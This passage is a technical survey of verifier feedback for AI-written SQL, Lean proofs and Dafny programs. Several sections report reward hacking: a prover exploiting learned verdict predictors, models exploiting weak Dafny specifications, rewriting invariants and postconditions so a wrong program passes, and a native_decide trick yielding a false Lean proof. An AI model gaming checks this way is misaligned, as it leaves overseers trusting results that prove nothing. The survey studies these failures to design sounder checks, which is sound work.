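Spider 2.0 uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and progress on it has been fast. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 23.6% on the Snow version with a basic agent, according to the benchmark's website, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. But the organisers publish the expected answers so that developers can test their own systems, and Jin and Zhu found seven questions where a system could pass only by deleting quotation marks that the question didn't mention. The organisers revised the gold queries in October 2025,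 after Jin and Zhu's audit, so the error rate they found may no longer apply.

### Rewards during training

When a training set includes a gold query for every question, the usual method is to run both the model's query and the gold query and reward the model if the results match. But this method passes on both kinds of mistake described above.

Zhu and Choi measured accidental matches while training Kimi K2.6. They checked each rewarded query with VeriEQL, the tool SpotIt builds on, and found that 32.8% of the rewards went to queries that were not equivalent to the gold query. This share did not fall as the model improved. In one case, the model averaged the prices of individual items instead of whole orders, and got the right number because each of that customer's orders contained one item.

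To address this, they reduced the reward from 1 to 0.8 when VeriEQL found a difference. They kept most of the reward because the tool can fail. Together with penalties for ignoring the background notes that come with BIRD questions, this added 2.8 points on the questions with corrected gold queries and 3.8 on the fully corrected ones.

Correcting the gold queries mattered more. Training on the roughly 2,500 checked examples raised the model's accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points on the same two tests, while training on the original BIRD set, which is 3.8 times larger, lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0 points. The model had learned the annotators' mistakes. In one test, a model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

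### Checking a query without a gold query

Once people use the system, there is no gold query to match, so each new query has to be judged another way, even if training has improved the model. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods. One translates the query back into plain language and compares the translation with the original question. For query A, the translation might be "the average lateness of all loans, including those returned on time", which would help the librarian spot a misreading. The other runs the query on small invented inputs, much like unit tests for code.

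These checks caught 64% of the errors made by a strong query-writing system, which could then decline to answer. The checks are less useful if they also reject many correct queries. Zhu and Choi got a less encouraging result when they had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in BIRD's gold queries, questions and notes. The model could run up to 30 queries per example. About 91% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only a quarter of the errors that the experts eventually corrected. Mistakes that trained annotators have missed are probably harder to find than a model's mistakes.

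Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, propose scoring a query using only the question and the query's text. A language model lists the filters, totals and groupings the question calls for and checks whether the query contains them. This would catch a missing filter, but it would probably approve `branch = 'Leeds'`, which follows the question's wording but matches no rows.

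### Running queries on a live database

Voting with 30 samples can send 30 queries to the database for every question. This costs almost nothing on a small local database, but a cloud service such as BigQuery may charge for the amount of data each query scans. Borchmann and Wydmuch tried voting without running the queries. They got each query's execution plan from the database, which lists the table scans, joins and other operations it would perform, and compared the plans. With 30 samples, this lost less than one point for 12 of 17 models, although Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.8. However, a plan does not contain the query's results, and these tests used SQLite, a small local database system, rather than a cloud warehouse. Zhu and Choi limited their model to five rounds of exploratory queries and stopped any query after 30 seconds, which limits the running time but not necessarily the amount a cloud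 service charges.

Access rights have to cover every query the system tries, because the results may enter the model's prompt even if the user never sees them. Arif and Singh describe applications that add their own filter, such as one on `tenant_id`, to restrict each customer to their own rows. It is sensible not to leave this decision to the model, but a filter added only to the final query would leave the earlier ones unprotected. Permissions set in the database would cover all of them. Arif and Singh describe how companies build these systems but give no evidence of how well the filters prevent leaks.

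Queries that change data are harder to try out. Running ten versions of a `DELETE` would remove rows ten times, and such a query may return no table to vote on. A system can instead run each version on a disposable copy, or inside a transaction that it then cancels, and compare the state of the data afterward. The benchmark *BIRD-INTERACT* includes tasks that add, change and delete records, and uses executable tests to check the outcome. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in scripted conversations and 17.00% when it could choose when to explore the database or ask a question. These low scores don't isolate the difficulty of changing data, because the tasks also contain ambiguous requests and follow-up questions. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

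Databases also change over time. If someone renames a column, an old query fails with an error that the model can read and act on. A column that keeps its name but changes its meaning is worse, because the query still runs. Arif and Singh leave the schema out of the evaluation so that their evaluator needs no updating, but it then has to assume that every table and column in the query exists. Looking up the current columns before each query is safer, though column descriptions can also be wrong. Zhu and Choi found a BIRD table whose notes swapped the codes for professors and students, an error that a model could discover only by looking at the rows.

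Ambiguous questions remain a problem even for the best systems. In 69% of the questions that Zhu and Choi's model still got wrong after voting, the model had interpreted the question reasonably but differently from the gold query. Background notes can settle some of these cases in advance. One BIRD note defines "sodium-free" as exactly zero sodium, but the model used its own threshold of under 5. After Zhu and Choi penalised the model for not working through the notes, failures of this kind fell from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23.

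If no note exists, the system can ask the user, as *BIRD-INTERACT* allows. A search like SpotIt's could supply the question, because it can compare two of the model's own queries without a gold query. For queries A and B, it might find a branch with two loans, one returned on time and one ten days late. The system could then ask the librarian whether the average for that branch should be five days or ten.

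## Lean: feedback on each step of a proof

The librarian's question about late books had two reasonable readings, and no query could show which one the librarian meant. A formal proof starts from a statement with exactly one meaning, though it may not be the meaning its author intended. Lean checks the proof against that statement. It can also check after every step and list what remains to be proved.

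### A short proof and its goals

Here is a small theorem about natural numbers. If *a* is at most *b*, then *a* is at most itself and at most *b* + 1.

```lean
theorem bounds (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : a ≤ a ∧ a ≤ b + 1 := by
  constructor
  · exact le_refl a
  · omega
```

The first line is the statement. `h` is a name for the assumption that `a ≤ b`, and `∧` means "and". The lines below it are *tactics*, commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. At first there is one goal, the whole claim after the colon. The tactic `constructor` splits it into two:

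```lean
h : a ≤ b
⊢ a ≤ a

h : a ≤ b
⊢ a ≤ b + 1
```

The proof may use anything above the `⊢` sign and must establish what follows it. `exact le_refl a` proves the first goal by citing a library theorem that every number is less than or equal to itself. `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, proves the second.

Some tactics are large programs, but nobody has to trust them. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) explains that Lean uses tactics to build a complete proof in its basic logic, and a small program called the *kernel* then checks that proof. If a bug in the `omega` tactic produced a faulty proof, the kernel would reject it.

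A model that can't yet prove the first part can write `sorry` there. Lean then issues a warning, treats that goal as proved for now and checks everything else. Agents use this to explore. In *h1* (2026), the system compiles the file after every edit and reports the goal at each remaining `sorry`. The finished proof cannot contain any `sorry`.

### Advantages over tests

Lean can check a proof that stops partway, for example after `constructor`, whereas Lavon and colleagues had to invent endings for a half-written Python function before they could learn anything from running it. Lean applies tactics one at a time and returns either the new goals or an error that identifies the faulty tactic (*ProofBridge*, 2025). This works because Lean internally represents an unfinished proof as a well-formed object with holes, which are the open goals (*LeanTree*, 2025).

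The theorem also covers every value of *a* and *b*, so a table of stored answers would not prove it, though such a table was enough to pass the three tests for `first_unique`.

It is therefore hard to get Lean to accept a wrong proof, though people can weaken the check. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean apparently accepting a very short proof of that theorem. The proof used a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When given an extremely distant position, the function's formal definition returned an empty text, while its compiled version returned the whole text. Together, these results gave a "proof" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

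The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code and records this as an extra axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a proof depends on. A system that rewards a model for proofs should therefore check these axioms as well as whether Lean accepts the proof.

### Accepted steps that lead nowhere

The first goal in the example is `a ≤ a`. Instead of `exact le_refl a`, a model might write:

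```lean
  · apply le_of_lt
```

This line cites the theorem that `a < b` implies `a ≤ b`. Lean accepts the step and replaces the goal `a ≤ a` with `a < a`. The reasoning is valid, since `a ≤ a` would follow from `a < a`. But no number is less than itself, so nobody can finish the proof without deleting the line.

When a tactic replaces a goal *G* with new goals *G*₁ to *G*ₖ, Lean guarantees only that

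$$G_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G_k \;\Rightarrow\; G.$$

The reverse need not hold, so the new goals can be harder to prove than the old one, or false. In the terms used for Rust, a check that accepts a draft as long as every tactic works is complete (apart from timeouts) but not sound. As with Rust, no algorithm can be both sound and complete.

Other steps are true but irrelevant. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all *a* and *b*. The model put nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the nine results and called `omega`, which cannot reason about an unknown function. Lean reported its first error at the `omega` call. It had accepted every earlier step, although none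 had brought the proof closer.

The number of open goals is also a poor measure of progress. `constructor` is the right step even though it raises the number from one to two, while `apply le_of_lt` leaves the number unchanged but makes the goal unprovable.

### Search and estimates of progress

Because Lean's feedback on a single step provides so little information, many systems try several steps and can backtrack. *LeanTutor* (2026), a system for helping students with proofs, uses a language model to generate 12 possible next tactics, ranked by how likely they are to be right. It discards those that Lean rejects. A separate check then removes tactics that return to an earlier goal or cite a forbidden theorem, such as the one the student is trying to prove. The system explores the remaining tactics depth-first, following one line of proof until it succeeds or gets stuck.

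The check for repeated goals would catch a model that swaps the two sides of a sum and then swaps them back. It would not catch `apply le_of_lt`, because the resulting goal, `a < a`, is new. The search would have to try and fail to prove `a < a` before backtracking.

A learned estimate of progress could save some of that effort. LeanProgress predicts how many steps a proof still needs, and a search can use this to decide which draft to extend. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) lists it among earlier work. Unlike Lean's verdict, the estimate can be wrong. For example, it may predict few remaining steps for a false goal, since `a < a` is as short as `a ≤ a`.

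Search can take a lot of computation. InternLM2.5-StepProver, one of the systems Kim and Yun list for comparison, solved 58.5% of the MiniF2F test set of formalised competition problems with a budget of 76,800 search steps per problem (4 × 32 × 600). Kim and Yun instead trained a model to write better complete proofs, using Lean's checks of individual tactics.

### Scoring tactics during training

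Kim and Yun add a score for each tactic to the usual pass-or-fail reward. If *j* is the position of the first tactic with an error, tactic *k* receives

$$\varphi_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof passes} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j \\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

Every tactic from the first error onward counts as faulty, even if Lean reports no error in it, because the model wrote it to continue a proof that had already failed.

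The model writes four proofs of each theorem, and the training method compares them. Let *g* be 1 for a proof that passes and 0 otherwise. Each token *t* then gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training makes the token more or less likely:

$$A_t = \frac{g - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)} + \mathbf{1}[t \text{ is the first token of tactic } k]\,\big(\varphi_k - \text{mean}(g)\big)$$

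The tactic score affects only the first token because that token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `constructor`, and the rest of the step depends on this choice. The formula gives these advantages when one of the four proofs passes and when none does:

| Token | One proof passes | No proof passes |
|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in the successful proof | +2.48 | – |
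| First token of a tactic before the error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| First token of a tactic at or after the error | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| Any other token in a failed proof | −0.58 | 0 |

The penalties for an accepted tactic and a faulty one in the same failed proof differ by only 0.05. This difference matters most when no proof passes, because the model then learns nothing from the ordinary reward. But the `omega` that failed on the false goal would be penalized more than `apply le_of_lt`.

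Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 proofs passed. ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Training of STP-Lean | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Reward for whole proofs only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
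| Both, without spreading the first error | 58.2% | 18.3% |
| Both, with tactic scores on every token | 57.8% | 18.1% |
| Both, with the same penalty before and after the error | 58.7% | 18.1% |

With 64 proofs per problem, the full method gained 2.5 points on MiniF2F and nothing on ProofNet. It scored 1.3 points higher on MiniF2F than rewarding whole proofs only, a difference of about three of the 244 test problems. With 32 proofs per problem, the method raised the ProofNet score from 17.2% to 18.6%. A second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained 0.6 points on MiniF2F and 0.8 on ProofNet with 64 proofs.

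In the last row of the table, the penalty depends only on whether the whole proof passed, not on Lean's verdicts on individual tactics. That version still achieved 2.0 points of the full method's 2.5-point gain on MiniF2F, and with 32 proofs it beat the full method, 57.7% to 57.1%. Most of the MiniF2F gain seems to come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Lean's verdicts on individual tactics may have added about a point on ProofNet, where the version without them did worse.

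Kim and Yun motivate their scores by assuming that the chance of completing a proof rises with each accepted step and drops to zero at the first error. But the chance is already zero after `apply le_of_lt`, even though Lean has reported no error. They acknowledge this problem when they discuss the Olympiad example, where their scores single out the final `omega` and miss the unproductive plan that led to it.

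### Repairing proofs from error messages

A rejected tactic gives the model more information, because Lean's message usually contains the position, the reason and the current goal. To teach models to use these messages, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, needed many broken proofs with their corrections, but public collections consist almost entirely of correct ones. They therefore broke 39,492 correct proofs by replacing a theorem with a related one, swapping tactics for similar ones, or having a language model rewrite either a single line or everything after a certain line. They kept about 260,000 versions that Lean rejected, each with its error message and goal.

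Models then had one attempt at repairing each of 1,835 other broken proofs:

| Model | All errors | Swapped tactic | Swapped theorem | Rewritten line | Rewritten ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on repairs | 27.4% | 39.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 15.5% | 19.6% | 12.7% | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B, trained on repairs | 34.6% | 41.7% | 36.8% | 18.5% | 20.8% |
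| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 26.8% | 34.2% | 23.0% | 28.5% | 32.6% |

After training, the small Qwen model slightly outscored a specialised prover eight times its size. When trained only to repair proofs, and not to explain the errors as well, it reached 31.2%. The explanations had some value of their own, because DeepSeek repaired 29% of the proofs with the trained model's explanations and 4% with the untrained model's.

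For Goedel-Prover 8B, though, the whole improvement came from swapped tactics and theorems, so the model may partly have learned to reverse the swaps. Its score hardly changed on the lines and endings that a language model had written, which are probably closer to the mistakes a prover makes in practice. All the models saw the error messages, so the scores don't measure how much the messages helped.

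An error can appear far from its cause, for instance when a proof cites the wrong theorem early and fails only when it uses the result. One mistake can also produce dozens of messages, as in Rust. *Sage* (2026), a system for writing formal statements, shows the model only the first five errors and tells it to fix the first one before the others. It also shows the model its earlier failed fixes, because models sometimes alternate between two conflicting fixes.

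An error message about one step can't show that the whole plan is wrong. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a prover's work on a problem from the 1966 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. The first attempt relied on a chain of false intermediate claims, and each correction responded to Lean's latest error but kept the false claims. Starting over several times with the same amount of computation produced a valid proof. *Fix, Not Just Resample* addresses this problem by limiting how often its search may repair a rejected tactic, which leaves time to try new ones.

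### Predicting Lean's verdict

In each training step of the prover that Milikic and colleagues studied, 64 parallel Lean processes took about 420 seconds to check 1,024 proofs, which was 40% of the step's total time. They stopped any check that ran longer than 60 seconds, so some correct proofs earned no reward. When they gave 870 of the interrupted checks ten minutes each, Lean finished 797 and accepted 58% of those.

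They therefore trained two models to predict Lean's response, using 4.84 million proofs that Lean had already checked. One model outputs only true or false. The other copies the proof and inserts the predicted goals before each tactic, along with an error message where it predicts that Lean will fail. The system classifies a proof as valid only if both models predict that it is.

The prediction matched Lean's result on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs from three public provers; 41% of the proofs were valid. One graphics processor handled 3.5 proofs per second, 4.2 times the rate of the Lean processes.

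During training, the system runs Lean and the predictors at the same time. When the predictions are ready, after about 90 seconds, it keeps the verdicts Lean has already returned (about 43% of them) and fills in the rest with predictions. Milikic and colleagues compared this with simply giving Lean less time, using all 488 MiniF2F problems:

| Source of rewards | Solved with 1 proof | Solved with 32 proofs | Time per training step |
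|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean and predictions | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |

The predictions cut the time per step by 31% with almost no loss. They were less reliable on invalid proofs, where feedback is most useful. In a sample of 1,002 such proofs, the model that writes out goals and errors accepted 260 without predicting any error. The goals and messages it predicted also matched Lean's much less often than on valid proofs.

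The prover also seems to have learned to exploit the predictors. They accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs early in training and 28.9% by step 250. For the true-or-false model alone, the rate reached 74.1%. Real verdicts on part of each batch probably limited the damage, and Lean checked all the proofs in the final evaluation.

### Python's trace guidance with goals instead of traces

The model that copies a proof and inserts the expected goals produces something close to an annotated execution trace. If Lean supplied the real goals, the same format could replace the traces in Lavon and colleagues' method. The following adaptation is hypothetical.

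Suppose the model has written the statement of `bounds` and `constructor`. The system samples three continuations of two tactics each:

```lean
-- continuation A
  · apply le_of_lt
    omega

-- continuation B
  · exact le_refl a
  · apply le_trans h

-- continuation C
  · rw [h]
  · omega
```

Lean runs each one, with `sorry` in any place that still lacks a proof, and reports the open goals after each tactic:

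| Continuation | After one tactic | After two tactics |
|---|---|---|
| A | `a < a` and `a ≤ b + 1` | Error: `omega` can't prove `a < a` |
| B | `a ≤ b + 1` | `b ≤ b + 1` |
| C | Error: `rw` can't rewrite with the inequality `h` | – |

These goals and errors replace the traces in the prompt and the guidance formula. The error in A and the progress in B should make `exact` more probable than `apply`. The model writes one tactic, and the system samples again. If a continuation closes every goal, the proof is complete and the system can stop. Each continuation needs only one run, whereas the Python method needed one run per test.

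Lean's feedback mainly lacks a comparison with an expected result, which the tests for `first_unique` supplied. If continuation A had stopped after one tactic, the prompt would contain only the goal `a < a`, and the model would have to identify it as false. Strong guidance could then favour a bad step because Lean had accepted it.

Trying small numbers could replace some of this missing information. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, the assumption `a ≤ b` holds and `a < a` fails, so the goal has no proof and the system can warn the model. This works only where Lean can compute whether such statements hold. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), Lean's `decide` tactic can do so for natural numbers, integers and finite sets, but not for real numbers.

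The method would also need to backtrack, since no further line can complete a proof after `apply le_of_lt`. Speed is another obstacle. A failed Python task used about 10,000 executions, and one run per continuation instead of three would reduce this to about 3,300. At the rate Milikic and colleagues achieved with 64 Lean processes, 3,300 checks would take over an hour. They were checking complete proofs, however, and checking one more tactic from a saved state should be faster.

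### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

By late 2026, teams of agents were using Lean on a far larger scale, though without steering token probabilities. In August, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

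Anthropic reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful attempt used *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform that keeps all the theorem statements in a graph of their dependencies. An agent could prove a theorem from simpler ones that nobody had proved yet, using `sorry` in place of their proofs. Lean checked each proof separately, so many agents could work at once.

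This arrangement has the same weakness as `apply le_of_lt`. Lean will accept a proof that relies on a false statement, and the error appears only when someone tries to prove that statement. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

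The agents were also poor at judging how much work remained. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. They estimated a few days for a lemma until one of them noticed that it depended on a result they expected to take months.

Lean had checked each theorem separately, so the team rebuilt the whole proof as a single project. It contained no `sorry` and used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent version of the kernel also accepted it.

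In October, the company Axiom Math completed a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a proof of about 43.1 million lines. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the work exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems involved, and that their proof avoids it by using a different argument.

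## Verified programs: proofs against a written specification

Before software can prove a program correct, someone has to write a specification of what the program should do, because most programs don't come with one. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, has a one-line statement whose meaning mathematicians agreed on long before Lean existed.

In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, the programmer writes the specification next to the code. An automatic solver then looks for the proof, so a simple program doesn't need a list of tactics like the one in a Lean proof.

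### A loop and its invariant

This Dafny method adds the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

```dafny
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

`requires` introduces the *precondition*, which the caller must guarantee. `ensures` introduces the *postcondition*, which the method guarantees in return. Here the postcondition is the usual formula for the sum, s = n(n + 1)/2, doubled to avoid the fraction. A *loop invariant* is a statement that holds before the first pass through the loop and after every pass.

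Dafny can't run the loop for every possible `n`. Instead it derives logical conditions from the code, including these three:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{before the loop:}\quad & 2 \cdot 0 = 0 \cdot (0 + 1)\\
\text{one pass:}\quad & 2s = i(i+1) \;\Rightarrow\; 2(s + i + 1) = (i+1)(i+2)\\
\text{after the loop:}\quad & 2s = i(i+1) \,\wedge\, i = n \;\Rightarrow\; 2s = n(n+1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The loop stops only when `i < n` is false, and the first invariant keeps `i` from exceeding `n`, so `i` equals `n` after the loop. Dafny passes each condition to an *SMT solver*, the kind of program SpotIt uses to compare queries. If the solver proves that no values make the condition false, the condition holds for every `n`.

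Without the second invariant, the program still computes the right sum, but Dafny reports that it can't prove the postcondition. The error points to the `ensures` line and the place where the method returns, though neither needs to change. After a loop, Dafny can use only the invariants to reason about the variables the loop changed, so it has to allow for `s` having any value. The solver might return `n = 3` and `s = 100` as a counterexample, although no run of the program ends with those values.

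The reported line can also mislead a model when the program has a real bug. Suppose the two lines in the loop body are in the wrong order, so the method returns 3 instead of 6 for `n = 3`. Dafny reports that the loop doesn't maintain `2 * s == i * (i + 1)`. A model can remove this error by changing the invariant to `2 * s == i * (i - 1)`, which is true of the faulty loop. Dafny then reports an error at the postcondition instead. If the model also changes the postcondition to match the faulty loop, Dafny accepts the wrong program.

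Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that users often have to supply invariants and other hints, which require knowledge of logic that most developers lack. It describes a tool in which a language model proposes the missing hints.

### VerMCTS: a verifier inside a tree search

*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) runs a verifier while a model is still writing. It works in Dafny and in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps many drafts, repeatedly picks a promising one to extend, and updates the scores. Such a search often scores a draft by having the model finish it, but VerMCTS uses the verifier instead, so scoring requires no extra model output.

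The model adds one line at a time in Dafny, or one command in Coq. After `datatype Expr =`, the start of a type definition, the verifier can't give a verdict, so the score is 0 and the model writes another line. Once the type has its first case, the draft passes, and the system scores it +1 and adds it to the tree. If the verifier finds an error, or there is still no verdict after a fixed number of lines, the system discards the new lines and records −1 for the draft they extended.

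To choose the next draft *d*, the search uses

$$\text{score}(d) = p_d\, c\, \sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_d}} + \bar v_d$$

where *N* counts visits and $\bar v_d$ is the average verdict so far. The first term favours drafts that the search has rarely tried. Each draft also has a special option, to go back and write a different continuation. The weight *p* is 1 for ordinary drafts and 0.1 for this option, and *c* is 3. Suppose a draft passed its first check and its next five extensions failed. It still scores about 1, against 0.4 for writing an alternative. After 20 failures it scores about 0.25 against 0.5, and the search writes the alternative.

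The verifier's verdicts on unfinished programs are not fully reliable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume that no later text can fix a draft the verifier has rejected. But Dafny lets a function call another one defined further down the file, so a draft that calls an unwritten helper seems to be an exception. A score of +1, which means the verifier has accepted the draft so far, is optimistic, as they acknowledge. For example, one of their tasks is to write a function that inserts a number into a search tree and then prove that the new tree contains it. A function that inserts nothing would pass its own check, and the mistake would surface only when the model tried the proof.

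Feedback also arrives late in Dafny, because the verifier checks whole functions. In one example, a clause near the top of a function is wrong, but the system confirms the mistake only when the function is complete.

The tests used nine small tasks in Dafny and six of the same tasks in Coq, with a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. With a limit of 5,000 generated tokens, VerMCTS's average success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of repeatedly sampling whole programs. In Dafny this was a fourfold improvement, and in Coq whole-program sampling solved nothing. Limiting tokens makes the comparison fairer than counting attempts, but it leaves out the time the verifier takes.

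A search that judged partial drafts by completing them came second. Showing the model the verifier's error messages after each complete attempt did worst. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that their model responded poorly to errors in such rare languages, which makes the result a poor guide to current models.

### Agents and tree search in 2026

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, repeated the contest with stronger models. The benchmark has 423 tasks in Lean, each requiring a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. In the ordinary agent loop, the model writes an attempt, reads Lean's response, and tries again. It can also search Lean's mathematical library between attempts. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks this way, with up to 50 model calls per task.

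Yao then built two tree searches in which an agent directs the branching. The first branches from unfinished proofs, much as VerMCTS branches from unfinished programs. The second branches from a subagent's full working context, including what it has already tried. The second solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks than the plain agent and used fewer tokens. The plain agent remained better on the hardest tasks, where Yao found that uninterrupted work mattered most.

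Splitting a task into parts can help more. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a system that breaks a Lean proof into smaller goals, works on them separately and repairs them using Lean's messages. It solved 69.2% of a pilot set, compared with 46.2% when the same model repaired the proof directly. The pilot set may have had only 13 tasks, since 9 and 6 out of 13 would give these percentages. The full system also included a component for revising proofs, so splitting the task does not account for the whole gain. On *VERINA* (2025), a larger benchmark, the system solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved. Results on proofs from a real cryptography library were weak.

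So guidance on drafts no longer generally beats a good agent, though it can save tokens on some tasks. Current models can read an error message and repair a complete attempt, which the 2024 model apparently could not. An agent working in Lean can also check a draft at any point by writing `sorry` in the gaps. None of these experiments used a verifier's output to adjust token probabilities, the way Lavon and colleagues did with Python traces.

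### Timeouts and fragile proofs

An SMT solver can prove a condition, find values that seem to break it, or stop without an answer. The last outcome is common because no algorithm can settle every statement that involves multiplying unknown whole numbers, as in `i * (i + 1)`. The conditions for `Sum` are easy to prove by multiplying out the brackets. With harder formulas, the solver may reach its time limit without settling whether the condition is true.

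A tree search has no good way to score a timeout. If it counts the timeout as a failure, it may discard a correct draft, and if it counts it as a pass, it may build on an incorrect one. The timeout message also gives a model no basis for choosing between changing the program, adding a hint and allowing more time. Lean has the same problem to a lesser degree, where most of the interrupted checks that Milikic and colleagues allowed to finish showed that the proof was valid.

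Automatic proofs can also break after harmless edits. The solver uses rules of thumb to choose which facts to combine first, and renaming a variable or adding an unrelated function can change that order enough that a proof that took a second times out. Programmers often respond by adding assertions, which are intermediate facts that shorten the solver's search. When a system checks many versions of a draft, a proof that fails after a small change may therefore not indicate an error in that change.

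Proofs written out step by step depend less on such luck, but they also need maintenance. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a cryptographic library in C with two proofs in Rocq. A change to the specification may require new work on both proofs, and a change to the code may require work on one of them. A large file took about 85 seconds to compile, so the project used a tool that checked single steps in seconds. A machine with 64 GB of memory often had room for only one agent to run Rocq at a time.

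### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks for a method that sorts a list, and writes only that the output must be in order:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this. The postcondition says that any earlier item of `b` is no larger than any later one, and an empty list has no items to compare. The proof is correct for every input, and the method is useless. Strengthening the specification takes several attempts:

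| The output must | Wrong output still allowed for [2, 1, 2] |
|---|---|
| Be in order | [] |
| Also have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also contain the same set of values | [1, 1, 2] |
| Contain each value as often as the input does | None |

In Dafny the last requirement is `multiset(a) == multiset(b)`. Together with the ordering rule, it leaves only the correct answer.

Preconditions can also be wrong. In one *VERINA* task, a model wrote a precondition requiring *k* to be smaller than the number of distinct items in a list, although the task allows the two to be equal. A program proved correct under that precondition could do anything when they are equal.

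Training makes such gaps more dangerous, as it does with weak tests. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewards from Dafny raised a model's verification score from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications. After underspecified and exploitable tasks were removed, training that let the model revise its answers raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

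### Measured rates of missing and weak specifications

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python once the verifier accepts it. They used Claude Opus 4.7, made ten attempts at each task and examined what Dafny had to prove.

| Benchmark | Attempts accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | With a postcondition that uses a definition from the specification |
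|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

At least 89% of the accepted programs on each benchmark had no postcondition. For these, Dafny proved little more than that the program terminates and avoids errors such as reading outside a list. The examples in the original prompt had no postconditions either, which probably explains most of the result. The last column is too strict a measure of quality, since a postcondition can be meaningful without using a separately defined term. About 93% of the HumanEval attempts passed the ordinary tests, and those results, rather than Dafny's approval, are the reason to believe that most of the programs were fine.

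Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which requires a postcondition tied to the specification and translates the result into Rust. On a Rust version of MBPP, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 124 of these programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On competition problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 verified programs (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests rather than from bad specifications.

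Theorems translated from ordinary mathematics have a similar error rate. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, some with machine-checked files. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 such files (13%) did not state the theorems their papers claimed.

### Testing a specification

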